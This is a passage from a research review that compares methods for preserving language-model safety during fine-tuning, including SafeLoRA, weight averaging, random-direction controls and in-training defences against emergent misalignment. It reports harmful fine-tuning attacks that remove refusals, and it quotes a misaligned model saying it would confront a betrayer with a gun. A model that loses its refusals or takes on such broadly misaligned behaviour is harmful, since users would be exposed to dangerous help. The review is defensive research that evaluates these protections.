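Kim and colleagues explain their results with the idea of a safety basin, a region around the starting weights in which the model stays safe. Large steps carry the model out of this region. In their experiments, models that had moved farther from the starting weights tended to have higher attack success. They also added random noise to the starting model's weights. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model's safety was gone, while its MT-Bench score had declined only slowly. They conclude that safety is more fragile than general ability.

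Distance can't be all that matters. Noise of that size in about seven billion weights moves the model a distance of roughly 330, whereas the fine-tuned models in their plot lie within about 6 of the start. If the plot shows ordinary distance across all the weights, fine-tuning damages safety with far less movement than random noise does, so the direction must matter a great deal. The L2 penalty results also suggest this. The penalty restrains movement in every direction, and on Alpaca it left attack success at 18.46%, the same as plain fine-tuning, while lowering utility from 4.98 to 4.13.

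Joshi and colleagues looked for such a warning sign in how far the weights moved, but none of their three measures of distance showed a noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. They also disagree about batch size. They found that smaller batches taught the new task at least as well and caused no extra forgetting, as long as the learning rate was low enough to avoid catastrophic forgetting. Qi and colleagues' results partly fit this, since small batches did less harm at the lower of their two learning rates.

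Kim and colleagues tried three other simple restraints on fine-tuning. Averaging the fine-tuned weights equally with the starting weights apparently brought attack success below 3%, about as low as the moving average did, and kept utility fairly steady. Any advantage of the moving average over this one-step merge is therefore small. LoRA lowered attack success to 3.72%, although it was less safe than full fine-tuning in Qi and colleagues' Alpaca experiments. Gradient clipping lowered attack success only to 9.62%. Both methods scored 73.3 on harmless prompts, seven points below plain fine-tuning, and Kim and colleagues report no MT-Bench scores for them.

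### Lower learning rates on tasks with checkable answers

Joshi and colleagues used tasks with right answers and starting models that had room to improve, both of which this study lacks. They compared plain fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own answers, with a copy of itself that has seen the correct solution as the teacher. They tuned both methods to maximize the sum of learning and retention. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on nine older abilities for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points.

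| New task | Plain fine-tuning: gain / loss | Self-distillation: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Using software tools | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

On the first two tasks, a dedicated method had little or no advantage over well-tuned plain training. On the bar exam, the model trained with the dedicated method learned more and forgot about half as much, and no settings for plain training matched that result. When settings were chosen only by performance on the new task, plain training on chemistry gained another 2.2 points but lost 7.1 more points on older abilities.

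Self-distillation isn't a safety method, and only two of the nine older abilities, resisting jailbreaks and refusing harmful prompts, concern safety. But both are measured by tests in which the model writes free text, and those tests accounted for most of the losses. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests held up much better. A tuned baseline may therefore matter more for refusals than the averages suggest.

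Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn as much at a low learning rate as at a higher one. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that a lower rate reduces forgetting but doesn't reach the same performance on the new task, even with more epochs. Joshi and colleagues repeated that paper's worst case of forgetting, in which Llama-3.1-8B is trained on general-knowledge questions, and found settings at which the model learned more than the plain baseline and forgot essentially nothing. They partly agree with the paper, though, because in their own experiments a third epoch at a low rate didn't fully make up the difference.

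A lower learning rate can make a model both learn less and forget more. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one epoch at $5\times10^{-5}$ raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 14.7% to 44.3% on a maths competition and lowered its score for following instructions from 64.2% to 54.3%. At $1\times10^{-5}$, the model reached only 28.7% in maths, and its instruction-following score fell further, to 40.5%. A second epoch at the lower rate made up much of the shortfall in maths but almost none of the shortfall in instruction-following. The experiment used a base model and didn't measure refusals, but it shows that lowering the learning rate isn't a reliable way to preserve existing behaviour in every model.

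The evidence is thinner for safety itself. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to label film reviews at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, chosen because it taught the task well without much increase in harm. The model's resistance still broke down when the data contained enough harmful examples. In *DataRx*, a Mistral model with weak safety training lost much of its safety on harmless tasks even at $2\times10^{-5}$. Deciding the matter would require comparing a tuned plain run with a dedicated safety method at equal task accuracy, and neither result comes from such a comparison.

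### How much a tuned baseline can explain

A method's reported advantage can almost disappear when the learning rate is tuned for each method being compared. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants that their inventors had presented as substantial improvements. The methods worked best at different learning rates, and once each had a suitable one, their best task scores were within 1–2% of each other. Comparing protective methods at one shared learning rate risks the same error, because that rate may suit the protective method but not the baseline.

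*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) fine-tuned three newer models on Dolly, with and without first pruning some of their weights. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harm score after fine-tuning was 0.300 without pruning and 0.036 with it. The comparison uses a single learning rate, $5\times10^{-4}$, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap.

A common reason for not tuning the baseline is that a full search takes a lot of compute, and Kim and colleagues recommend the moving average partly for that reason. Joshi and colleagues describe a search that takes less. It starts with the smallest batch and halves the range of learning rates at each step, moving to lower rates whenever older abilities fall by more than two points. It needed four runs per task instead of 21, and found equally good settings on two tasks and slightly worse ones on the third.

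In Kim and colleagues' AdvBench results, such tuning removed between 56% and 79% of the unsafe replies across three models on Dolly and Llama-2 on Alpaca. These percentages are only a rough guide to other models and data, and some of the reduction may itself come from learning less, since learning wasn't properly measured. But if a method removes half of the unsafe replies left by an untuned baseline, that isn't yet evidence that the method does anything a lower learning rate wouldn't. On film reviews, *Lisa* removed only about 22% of the harmful replies, less than tuning did in any of these comparisons.

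Merging removed about 99% of the harmful replies on Farn and colleagues' medical task, and A-GEM did the same on Alssum and colleagues' coding task. Both matched the task score of the plain run, though A-GEM needed safety examples. In Kim and colleagues' comparisons on Dolly and Alpaca, tuning the learning rate and batch size never reduced harmful replies by that much.

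## Methods that project the update: SafeLoRA re-tested and random controls

A lower learning rate restrains the whole update, whereas projection methods are meant to remove only the part that endangers safety and keep the part that teaches the new task. SafeLoRA is a useful example because other researchers have re-tested it on tasks with checkable answers. A separate study has compared projections onto supposed safety directions with projections onto random ones, which is the most important control for this kind of method.

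### How SafeLoRA works

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two published versions of the same model. One is aligned, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the other is usually the base model that came before safety training. For each layer they subtract one set of weights from the other:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}.$$

They call $V$ the alignment matrix, and their hypothesis is that LoRA updates damage safety when they deviate from it. Training itself is ordinary LoRA. Afterwards, SafeLoRA multiplies each layer's finished update $\Delta W$ by a matrix $C$ built from $V$, and measures how similar the result is to the original update:

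$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\, C\Delta W\rangle_F}{\|\Delta W\|_F\,\|C\Delta W\|_F}.$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and sums the products, so $s$ is a cosine similarity. If $s$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, SafeLoRA replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$ in that layer. Otherwise it leaves the update unchanged. With a very low threshold the method is plain LoRA, and with a very high one it projects every layer. SafeLoRA needs no safety data or further training.

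There are two versions of $C$. The exact one is the standard formula for a projection matrix, and the other is a faster substitute:

$$\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}.$$

The substitute takes about 9 milliseconds to compute and the exact version about 2.2 seconds. Hsu and colleagues found that the substitute often gave better results too.

### Projecting a layer may nearly erase its update

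The exact formula projects onto the column space of $V$, the set of all outputs the matrix can produce. The layers that Hsu and colleagues trained in Llama-2-7B are square, with 4,096 rows and columns. If $V$ is invertible, its column space is the whole space and the formula reduces to the identity:

$$V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top = V\,V^{-1}(V^\top)^{-1}V^\top = I.$$

If $V$ had full rank, an exact projection would leave the update unchanged. But the projection cut the harmfulness score of a model trained on harmful data to 1.18 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.66 for plain LoRA. So either $V$ lacked full rank or rounding errors in the inverse had a large effect.

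The fast version isn't a true projection, since applying it twice gives a different result from applying it once. It multiplies the update by $\sigma_i^2/\|V\|_F$ along each direction, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $V$. These factors add up to $\|V\|_F$, so in an $n \times n$ layer their average is $\|V\|_F/n$, which is also the root-mean-square difference between the aligned and unaligned models in a single weight. If that difference is 0.001, the average factor is 0.001 too. The update shrinks less along the directions that alignment changed most, but most of it is still removed. The threshold test can't detect this because cosine similarity ignores size.

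If this is right, projecting a layer nearly restores its starting weights, and SafeLoRA works much like weight averaging applied to a few chosen layers. This is an inference from the formula, since Hsu and colleagues don't report how large the projected updates are, but their results on purely harmful data are consistent with it. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, plain LoRA raised attack success from 3.03% to 95.76%. SafeLoRA, applied to every layer, left it at 3.03%. The SafeLoRA model's other scores were also close to the starting model's, at 1.055 versus 1.058 for harmfulness and 6.34 versus 6.31 on MT-Bench.

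When all the data are harmful, learning nothing is the right outcome. But discarding the LoRA update would also have produced the starting model's scores, so this experiment can't show that the projection is selective.

### The original results on a useful task

Hsu and colleagues' better test was dialogue summarisation, a task on which the starting models had room to improve. They trained on 1,000 dialogues, with or without 100 harmful examples, and scored the summaries by their word overlap with reference summaries. Each cell below gives the summary score, then attack success on 330 harmful requests.

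| Model and training data | Starting model | LoRA | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, with harmful examples | 34.0 / 3.0% | 50.7 / 45.5% | 49.8 / 8.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, clean | 34.0 / 3.0% | 49.6 / 9.7% | 51.0 / 3.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with harmful examples | 28.7 / 6.4% | 49.4 / 20.6% | 49.0 / 10.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, clean | 28.7 / 6.4% | 49.0 / 7.3% | 47.6 / 7.0% |
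| Gemma, with harmful examples | 32.4 / 2.1% | 50.0 / 93.3% | 46.5 / 32.4% |

In the first row, SafeLoRA kept 95% of the task gain and avoided 86% of the safety loss, so a failure to learn the task can't explain its safety. With clean data, Llama-2 learned at least as much with SafeLoRA as without it, and failed to refuse 13 requests instead of 32. Llama-3 lost almost no safety on clean data, so SafeLoRA had little loss to prevent. On Gemma, SafeLoRA kept 80% of the gain and avoided 67% of the loss.

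For Llama-2, SafeLoRA projected only seven of 64 layers. In a sweep on the same task, Hsu and colleagues found the best balance between summary quality and safety at about that number, and projecting more layers tended to lower the summary score. But they also report a model trained on half harmful data that still scored 49.7 on summaries after SafeLoRA projected 34 layers. A model can apparently learn this task even when about half of its layer updates are shrunk or removed, so the task is an easy test for any method that discards part of the update.

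The table gives single runs, which may vary a lot. In an appendix, plain LoRA on what appears to be nearly the same mixture had an attack success of 18.2%, compared with 45.5% in the table, and a summary score of 46.2.

Their Alpaca results are harder to use. SafeLoRA cut attack success from 86.7% to 6.7%, but the only utility measure is MT-Bench, on which both fine-tuned models scored below the starting model. The two rival methods mix safety examples into the training data, and each got only about ten for some 50,000 Alpaca examples. With so few, the rivals' failure is weak evidence about how well mixing can work, though Hsu and colleagues treat it as a drawback of needing extra data. They left out Llama-3 because, at a suitable learning rate, training on Alpaca raised its attack success by only about three points. A higher rate damaged both safety and usefulness more.

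### The re-test on tasks with checkable answers

Vishnubhotla and colleagues adapted the official SafeLoRA code and fine-tuned two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen-3 models (4 and 8 billion). Four of their datasets have answers that a program can check: GSM8K, Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). For each model and dataset, they trained LoRA at two ranks and on two sets of layers for five epochs, which gave 20 checkpoints (saved copies) to choose from. They used the same learning rate throughout.

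They tested safety with 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections and used Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, to classify the replies.

The re-test used the most accurate plain LoRA checkpoint and two SafeLoRA checkpoints, the most accurate and the safest. The choice between the two SafeLoRA checkpoints matters a great deal. For Llama-8B on GSM8K, the safest kept only 17% of plain LoRA's gain, while the most accurate kept 97%.

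The comparison also favors SafeLoRA because its safest checkpoint was chosen for having the lowest of up to 20 harmfulness rates, while plain LoRA's checkpoint was chosen for accuracy. Harmfulness varied between epochs and settings, so plain LoRA's safest checkpoint would probably look safer than its most accurate one too. The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint was less harmful than the LoRA checkpoint in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, but this doesn't show how much the projection contributed.

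### Sixteen comparisons at the most accurate checkpoint

Comparing the most accurate checkpoint of each method is fairer. In the table, "better" means SafeLoRA was safer and at least as accurate, "worse" means it was less safe and less accurate, and "trade-off" means it was safer but less accurate. All scores are percentages. The last column marks accuracy gaps of about one point or less, harmfulness gaps below 0.1 points, and tasks that often made the models incoherent.

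| Task and model | Accuracy: LoRA / SafeLoRA | Harmfulness: LoRA / SafeLoRA | SafeLoRA's result | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-1B | 35.78 / 32.68 | 11.23 / 7.23 | Trade-off | |
| GSM8K, Llama-8B | 68.46 / 67.78 | 6.93 / 3.18 | Trade-off | Tiny accuracy gap |
| GSM8K, Qwen-4B | 72.78 / 79.08 | 8.46 / 6.94 | Better | |
| GSM8K, Qwen-8B | 76.80 / 81.58 | 7.03 / 5.86 | Better | |
| Science10k, Llama-1B | 55.40 / 47.40 | 10.76 / 8.27 | Trade-off | |
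| Science10k, Llama-8B | 74.07 / 69.93 | 3.62 / 6.72 | Worse | |
| Science10k, Qwen-4B | 75.27 / 76.80 | 14.15 / 8.31 | Better | |
| Science10k, Qwen-8B | 77.73 / 75.93 | 5.71 / 9.74 | Worse | |
| ARC, Llama-1B | 68.64 / 67.61 | 10.65 / 4.77 | Trade-off | Incoherence, tiny accuracy gap |
| ARC, Llama-8B | 85.60 / 85.60 | 6.51 / 5.17 | Better | Incoherence, equal accuracy |
| ARC, Qwen-4B | 86.89 / 85.86 | 48.74 / 5.75 | Trade-off | Incoherence, tiny accuracy gap |
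| ARC, Qwen-8B | 91.00 / 91.77 | 35.76 / 18.62 | Better | Incoherence, tiny accuracy gap |
| BoolQ, Llama-1B | 87.31 / 86.56 | 17.14 / 17.12 | Trade-off | Incoherence, both gaps tiny |
| BoolQ, Llama-8B | 90.81 / 90.69 | 7.78 / 10.02 | Worse | Incoherence, tiny accuracy gap |
| BoolQ, Qwen-4B | 90.06 / 89.94 | 5.18 / 5.21 | Worse | Incoherence, both gaps tiny |
| BoolQ, Qwen-8B | 91.31 / 90.94 | 7.10 / 8.16 | Worse | Incoherence, tiny accuracy gap |

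SafeLoRA does better in five cells, worse in five, and shows a trade-off in six. Vishnubhotla and colleagues summarise the Llama results more favourably, saying that SafeLoRA improves safety and consistently lowers capability. Their summary holds for the safest checkpoints, but at the most accurate checkpoints SafeLoRA made Llama-8B less safe than plain LoRA did on two of the four tasks.

The tally exaggerates some differences. ARC has only 389 test questions, so a gap of 1.03 points is four questions. On BoolQ, a gap of 0.12 points is two questions out of 1,600. Without ARC and BoolQ, eight cells remain, and only one of them has a tiny gap. Three of the eight are better, two are worse and three are trade-offs. SafeLoRA was safer on GSM8K with every model, but on Science10k it was safer with two models and less safe with the other two.

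Llama-8B on GSM8K is the cleanest comparison between checkpoints that learned nearly the same amount. The two differ by about nine maths problems solved, but plain LoRA gave about 128 harmful replies and SafeLoRA about 59. The starting model gave about 94, so SafeLoRA made the model safer than it was before fine-tuning, although the method uses no safety examples. Something about the altered maths update must have made harmful replies rarer, but we can't tell what from the harmfulness rate alone.

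On GSM8K, the Qwen models were more accurate after SafeLoRA had changed their updates than before. Plain LoRA may have changed the models too much, in which case a lower learning rate might also have improved both scores. Vishnubhotla and colleagues varied the rank, the layers and the number of epochs but not the learning rate. Some of the gain on GSM8K may also come from learning an answer format. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-8B scored 44.4%, below the smaller Qwen-4B's 57.7%, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that differences in format may have kept correct answers from being counted.

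SafeLoRA did worst with Qwen-8B on Science10k, where its safest checkpoint had 67.8% accuracy and 6.57% harmful replies. Plain LoRA's most accurate checkpoint was more accurate and gave fewer harmful replies. Undoing part of an update can make a model less safe as well as less able, possibly because training fits the updates in different layers to one another, and changing some of them afterwards leaves a combination that training never produced.

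Plain LoRA also often caused little safety loss for SafeLoRA to prevent. It left the model safer than before fine-tuning in five of the 16 cells, three of them with Qwen-4B. Outside ARC, the largest rise in harmfulness was from 9.39% to 17.14%, for Llama-1B on BoolQ, and the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint prevented almost none of it.

### Incoherent answers, judges and benchmarks

Models trained on ARC answered some harmful requests with a single letter, and training on BoolQ, whose answers are one word, had a similar effect. For example, a Llama-8B model trained on BoolQ answered "FALSE" when asked for a guide to destroying evidence of a murder. Llama Guard marked the reply unsafe, though it gave no help with the request.

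To detect the problem automatically, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to another model (here the old GPT-2). For Qwen-4B, checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to have higher harmfulness rates. They conclude that Llama Guard was misclassifying a lack of ability as a lack of safety, and recommend that researchers always report perplexity with safety scores.

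This changes the meaning of SafeLoRA's most impressive result, the fall from 48.74% to 5.75% for Qwen-4B on ARC. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observe that SafeLoRA reduces incoherence on these tasks, so much of the fall may come from the model writing sentences again, which Llama Guard can judge. The result is evidence of retained fluency more than retained refusals, though fluency is still useful because a model that can only answer with a letter is a poor assistant. They suggest also testing such models with safety prompts rewritten in the format of the fine-tuning task.

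Their results also depend on the judge and the prompts. Llama Guard and the SORRY-Bench judge, which counts compliance instead of harm, agreed more closely on larger models. When Llama-1B was trained on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between the first and last epochs while compliance rose overall. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B scored well below the starting model for harmfulness on SORRY-Bench but above it on 500 prompts chosen for clearly harmful intent.

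### Random directions as a control

The re-test compares SafeLoRA only with plain LoRA, so it can't show whether the alignment matrix matters. Any method that discards part of the update might have done as well. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with full fine-tuning on five models from the Llama and Qwen families.

They begin with the same difference $V$ between an aligned model and its base model, and use singular value decomposition to rank its directions by how much alignment changed the weights along them. The top $k$ directions form the columns of $U_k$, and

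$$P_k = U_kU_k^\top$$

projects onto them. A parallel projection keeps $P_k\Delta W$, the part of the update within these directions. An orthogonal projection keeps $(I-P_k)\Delta W$, everything else. There are two controls. One picks $k$ of the singular directions of $V$ at random, and the other takes its directions from a random matrix.

In separate runs, Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful examples, then kept a growing share of the directions. For a given $k$, all three kinds of projection kept about the same share of the update's squared size, but the top alignment directions generally affected behaviour more than random ones. With Llama-3.2-1B and a quarter of the directions kept, the maths model solved 21% of problems with alignment directions and 16–17% with random ones. The harmful model's harmfulness score was 3.29 with alignment directions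 and 3.05–3.11 with random ones. They conclude that the alignment directions are powerful for learning in general, not specific to safety.

On two of the larger models, however, the alignment directions mattered more for harm than for maths. On Llama-2-7B, with a quarter of the directions, the alignment directions kept 36% of the rise in harmfulness and random directions kept 10%, while for the maths gain the figures were 40% and 30%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the alignment directions also kept more of the harm than random directions did, but none of the maths gain. If this is more than noise, it counts against the hypothesis behind SafeLoRA, because SafeLoRA tries to keep the part of an update that lies along the alignment matrix.

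### Contaminated data, compared at equal accuracy

A developer is more likely to face a mixture of useful and harmful examples. Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a set of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then tested whether a projection could remove the harmful behaviour while keeping the maths ability. They report that it could not, and conclude that any gain in safety brings a proportional loss of usefulness.

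The paper's main table for this experiment doesn't report results for removal, although the text cites it as if it did. The scores are close to the starting model's when the fraction of directions is 0.01 and closest to the fully fine-tuned model's when it is 0.99, which is what happens when a projection keeps the chosen directions. Removing only 1% of the directions would leave a model close to the fine-tuned one. So the caption, which describes parallel projection, is right, and the results for removal appear only in graphs.

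They compare the methods at equal rank (the same number of directions). But each alignment direction carries more learning, so at equal rank, alignment directions tend to produce a model that has learned more. The table below therefore compares their contaminated-data results at equal maths accuracy, regardless of rank. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5, and a range covers several ranks or both random controls.

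| Model | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness, keeping alignment directions | Harmfulness, keeping random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 1.65 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68% | 1.76 | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 1.56–1.68 | 1.40–1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 1.67 | 1.63–1.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29% | 3.36 | 3.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 27% | 2.38 | 2.38 |

Neither kind of direction is consistently safer. Alignment directions look slightly better on Qwen2.5-3B at these two levels, but a random choice scored 1.65 at 66% accuracy, which is better than the alignment directions' result at 65%. Random directions look better on Qwen2.5-7B at 75%. The table therefore supports the narrower conclusion that keeping alignment directions protects no better than keeping random ones once the models have learned the same amount.

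Greater safety doesn't always come with a proportional loss of learning. With a random half of the update's directions, Llama-2-7B kept 50–60% of the maths gain but only 26–31% of the rise in harmfulness. Llama-3.2-1B also tended to keep more of the maths than of the harm, while the two shares were often close on Qwen2.5-7B. For some models, then, cutting down an update can remove more of the harm than of the learning, even when the directions aren't chosen for safety. Weight averaging may work for the same reason, and it would have been a useful third control.

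Ponkshe and colleagues report that removing alignment directions lowered maths accuracy faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. If this is right, removing random directions would give developers a less harmful model at the same maths accuracy. "No selective removal" would then be a fair description of these directions, but not of every possible projection.

These are single runs with accuracy rounded to whole points, and for Llama-2-7B one point is a tenth of the gain. The main table and the appendix also give different accuracies for Qwen2.5-1.5B at three of the five ranks. For Llama-2-7B, the harmfulness scores for alignment directions and for directions from a random matrix are identical at all five ranks, which would be a strange coincidence. That model's rise in harmfulness was also about a quarter smaller when 99% of the directions were kept, even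 when the directions were random, so either the scores are noisy or the projected models differ from the fine-tuned one in some other way.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

The top directions of $V$ might not be the ones that matter for safety, since alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold conversations. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to isolate safety by training base models only on safe replies, and got similar results. But the resulting models were barely safe. The training lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, so a projection had little safety to preserve.

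They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ hold the main directions of two updates, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

which is 0 for unrelated sets and 1 if one set contains the other. If safety had a subspace of its own, one would expect harmful training and the reversal of alignment to share the most directions. Instead, the largest overlap was between the maths update and the harmful update. This is suggestive but not decisive, because those two updates started from the same model and used the same training settings, and either could produce shared directions. A large overlap also doesn't rule out a few small directions with a strong effect on refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can control refusals in a given model by changing its internal activations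 along particular directions. Their objection is to the further assumption that such directions are specific to safety and survive fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues give evidence that safety is more concentrated than other abilities. They used 100 safety prompts and 100 science questions to measure how sensitive a model's answers are to changes in its weights. The single most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for safety and 27% for science. After training on 100 harmless examples, the largest sensitivity in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for safety but 1.2-fold for science.

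Refusals tend to resemble one another while science answers vary, so some of the difference in concentration may come from the answers themselves. The finding is also compatible with the random controls. Guo and colleagues looked for directions in which a small change would disturb refusals, while SafeLoRA and Ponkshe and colleagues used directions in which alignment had moved the weights. Subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's may miss some directions to which safety is sensitive.

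### Weighing the re-test against the random controls

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA without a random control. Ponkshe and colleagues used random controls, but the closest method to SafeLoRA they tested was a parallel projection that keeps only the top alignment directions. SafeLoRA itself shrinks directions by different amounts and leaves many layers unchanged. When the parallel projection kept 1% of directions, Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on contaminated data had a maths accuracy of 21% and a harmfulness score of 1.77, compared with 20% and 1.74 before fine-tuning. This supports the suspicion that projecting a layer mostly undoes its training.

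The re-test is better evidence than the random controls on whether SafeLoRA can help a developer. The maths results show that it can, though not reliably, and its failures on science questions show that success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another. The random controls are more useful for explaining why SafeLoRA helps, and they give little support to Hsu and colleagues' explanation. It more likely helps because it removes much of the update from a few layers, and learning some tasks takes less of the update than losing safety does.

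The missing experiment would take fairly little compute, because SafeLoRA acts only after training has finished. Starting from the same LoRA checkpoint, researchers could project the layers that SafeLoRA selects, project the same number of randomly chosen layers, replace $V$ with a random matrix of the same size, and average all the fine-tuned weights with those of the starting model. They would then vary the strength of each method and compare safety at equal accuracy. If SafeLoRA were safer than the other three at every accuracy level, its choice of layers and directions would explain the difference.

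Newer projection methods need the same control. Zhang (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, reports that GuardSpace cut the average harmful score of Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K to 3.6%, from 14.4% with AsFT, and raised accuracy from 26.0% to 28.0%. Because accuracy rose, GuardSpace's advantage in safety can't come from learning less maths. A comparison with random directions at 28% accuracy would help to show whether it comes from having found the right directions.

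## Defences against emergent misalignment, tested for learning

We can test whether a defence is selective by comparing it with random directions, or by training models on several kinds of task with the defence in place and seeing which ones they can still learn. Researchers who study emergent misalignment have done the second test more thoroughly than most, because their fine-tuning data teach bad behaviour and they have to measure separately whether a model learned it and whether it spread beyond the training task.

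### How a narrow lesson spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code and the models began to give harmful replies on subjects unrelated to programming. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version fine-tuned on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down and confront them with a gun.

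Narrow misalignment is the bad behaviour in the training data, and broad misalignment is its spread to other subjects. Here, acquisition means a rise in bad answers on the subject of the training data, and loss of retention means a rise in bad answers on other subjects.

### Five defences and four criteria

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on four datasets of 5,400 training examples each, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful advice about law, medicine and security.

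Two of the defences penalise change from the starting model. The KL penalty adds $\lambda D$ to the training loss, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the model being trained and the starting model on the training examples. The feature-space penalty replaces $D$ with the squared distance between the two models' internal activations.

Two other defences supply the bad trait from outside during training, so that the weights don't have to change as much to produce it. For persona-vector steering, Kaczér and colleagues had the model answer questions under an "evil" prompt and a "helpful" one, and averaged the difference in its activations at one layer. They added this vector, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations during training and left it out afterwards. Inoculation prompting instead uses a training prompt that tells the model it is an evil, malicious assistant, and the developer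 removes this instruction when training ends.

The last defence interleaves harmless instructions and answers with the fine-tuning data. Kaczér and colleagues tried choosing these examples at random and also choosing them by a score:

$$s_d = \frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $L_{\text{aligned}}(d)$ is an aligned model's average loss per token on the answer in example $d$, $\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d)$ is the average for several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. A high score means the answer is likely under the aligned model and unlikely under the misaligned ones. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset being tested. The best variant also left out refusals, which had made the models' replies less coherent. In the comparisons below, "selected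 safety data" means this variant, with 5% extra examples.

Kaczér and colleagues judged each defence by whether it prevented broad misalignment, allowed narrow misalignment, let the model learn harmless tasks well, and kept its replies coherent. To measure broad misalignment, they used eight open-ended questions in three formats each and had GPT-4o-mini score every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They measured narrow misalignment the same way, using 30 held-out questions from each dataset.

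### Harmless tasks that some defences block

The first harmless task was arithmetic with the operators swapped. In the easiest swapped version, the plus and multiplication signs exchange meanings, so 4 + 2 equals 8. In the hardest, all four operators change meaning. The second task was answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter model.

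| Training | Normal operators | Swapped, tier 1 | Swapped, tier 2 | Swapped, tier 3 | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| Feature-space penalty | 36.0 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| Persona vectors | 36.8 | 34.9 | 31.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.9 | 34.6 | 33.9 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
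| Selected safety data | 37.1 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 38.5 | 40.3 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about swapped operators. Its scores on all three tiers are identical to the starting model's. The penalty kept it too close to the starting model to learn, as the lower bound on divergence would suggest for a task the starting model almost never gets right. The penalty hadn't damaged the model, since it did better than any other on normal arithmetic.

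But the starting model also scored zero on Faroese, where the KL penalty did no harm. The two zeros may mean different things. Each Faroese answer is a phrase from the passage, and the starting model may often have been close to it but worded its reply differently. To learn the swapped operators, the model had to prefer answers that were wrong in all its earlier training. Kaczér and colleagues also report only one strength of the KL penalty for the arithmetic, $\lambda = 0.1$, so a weaker penalty might have let the model learn.

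These scores come from single runs. When Kaczér and colleagues repeated the Faroese experiment with five random seeds, plain fine-tuning averaged 40.7% and persona vectors averaged 48.9%, each with a spread of less than one point. So persona vectors did help the model learn Faroese, though nobody has established why.

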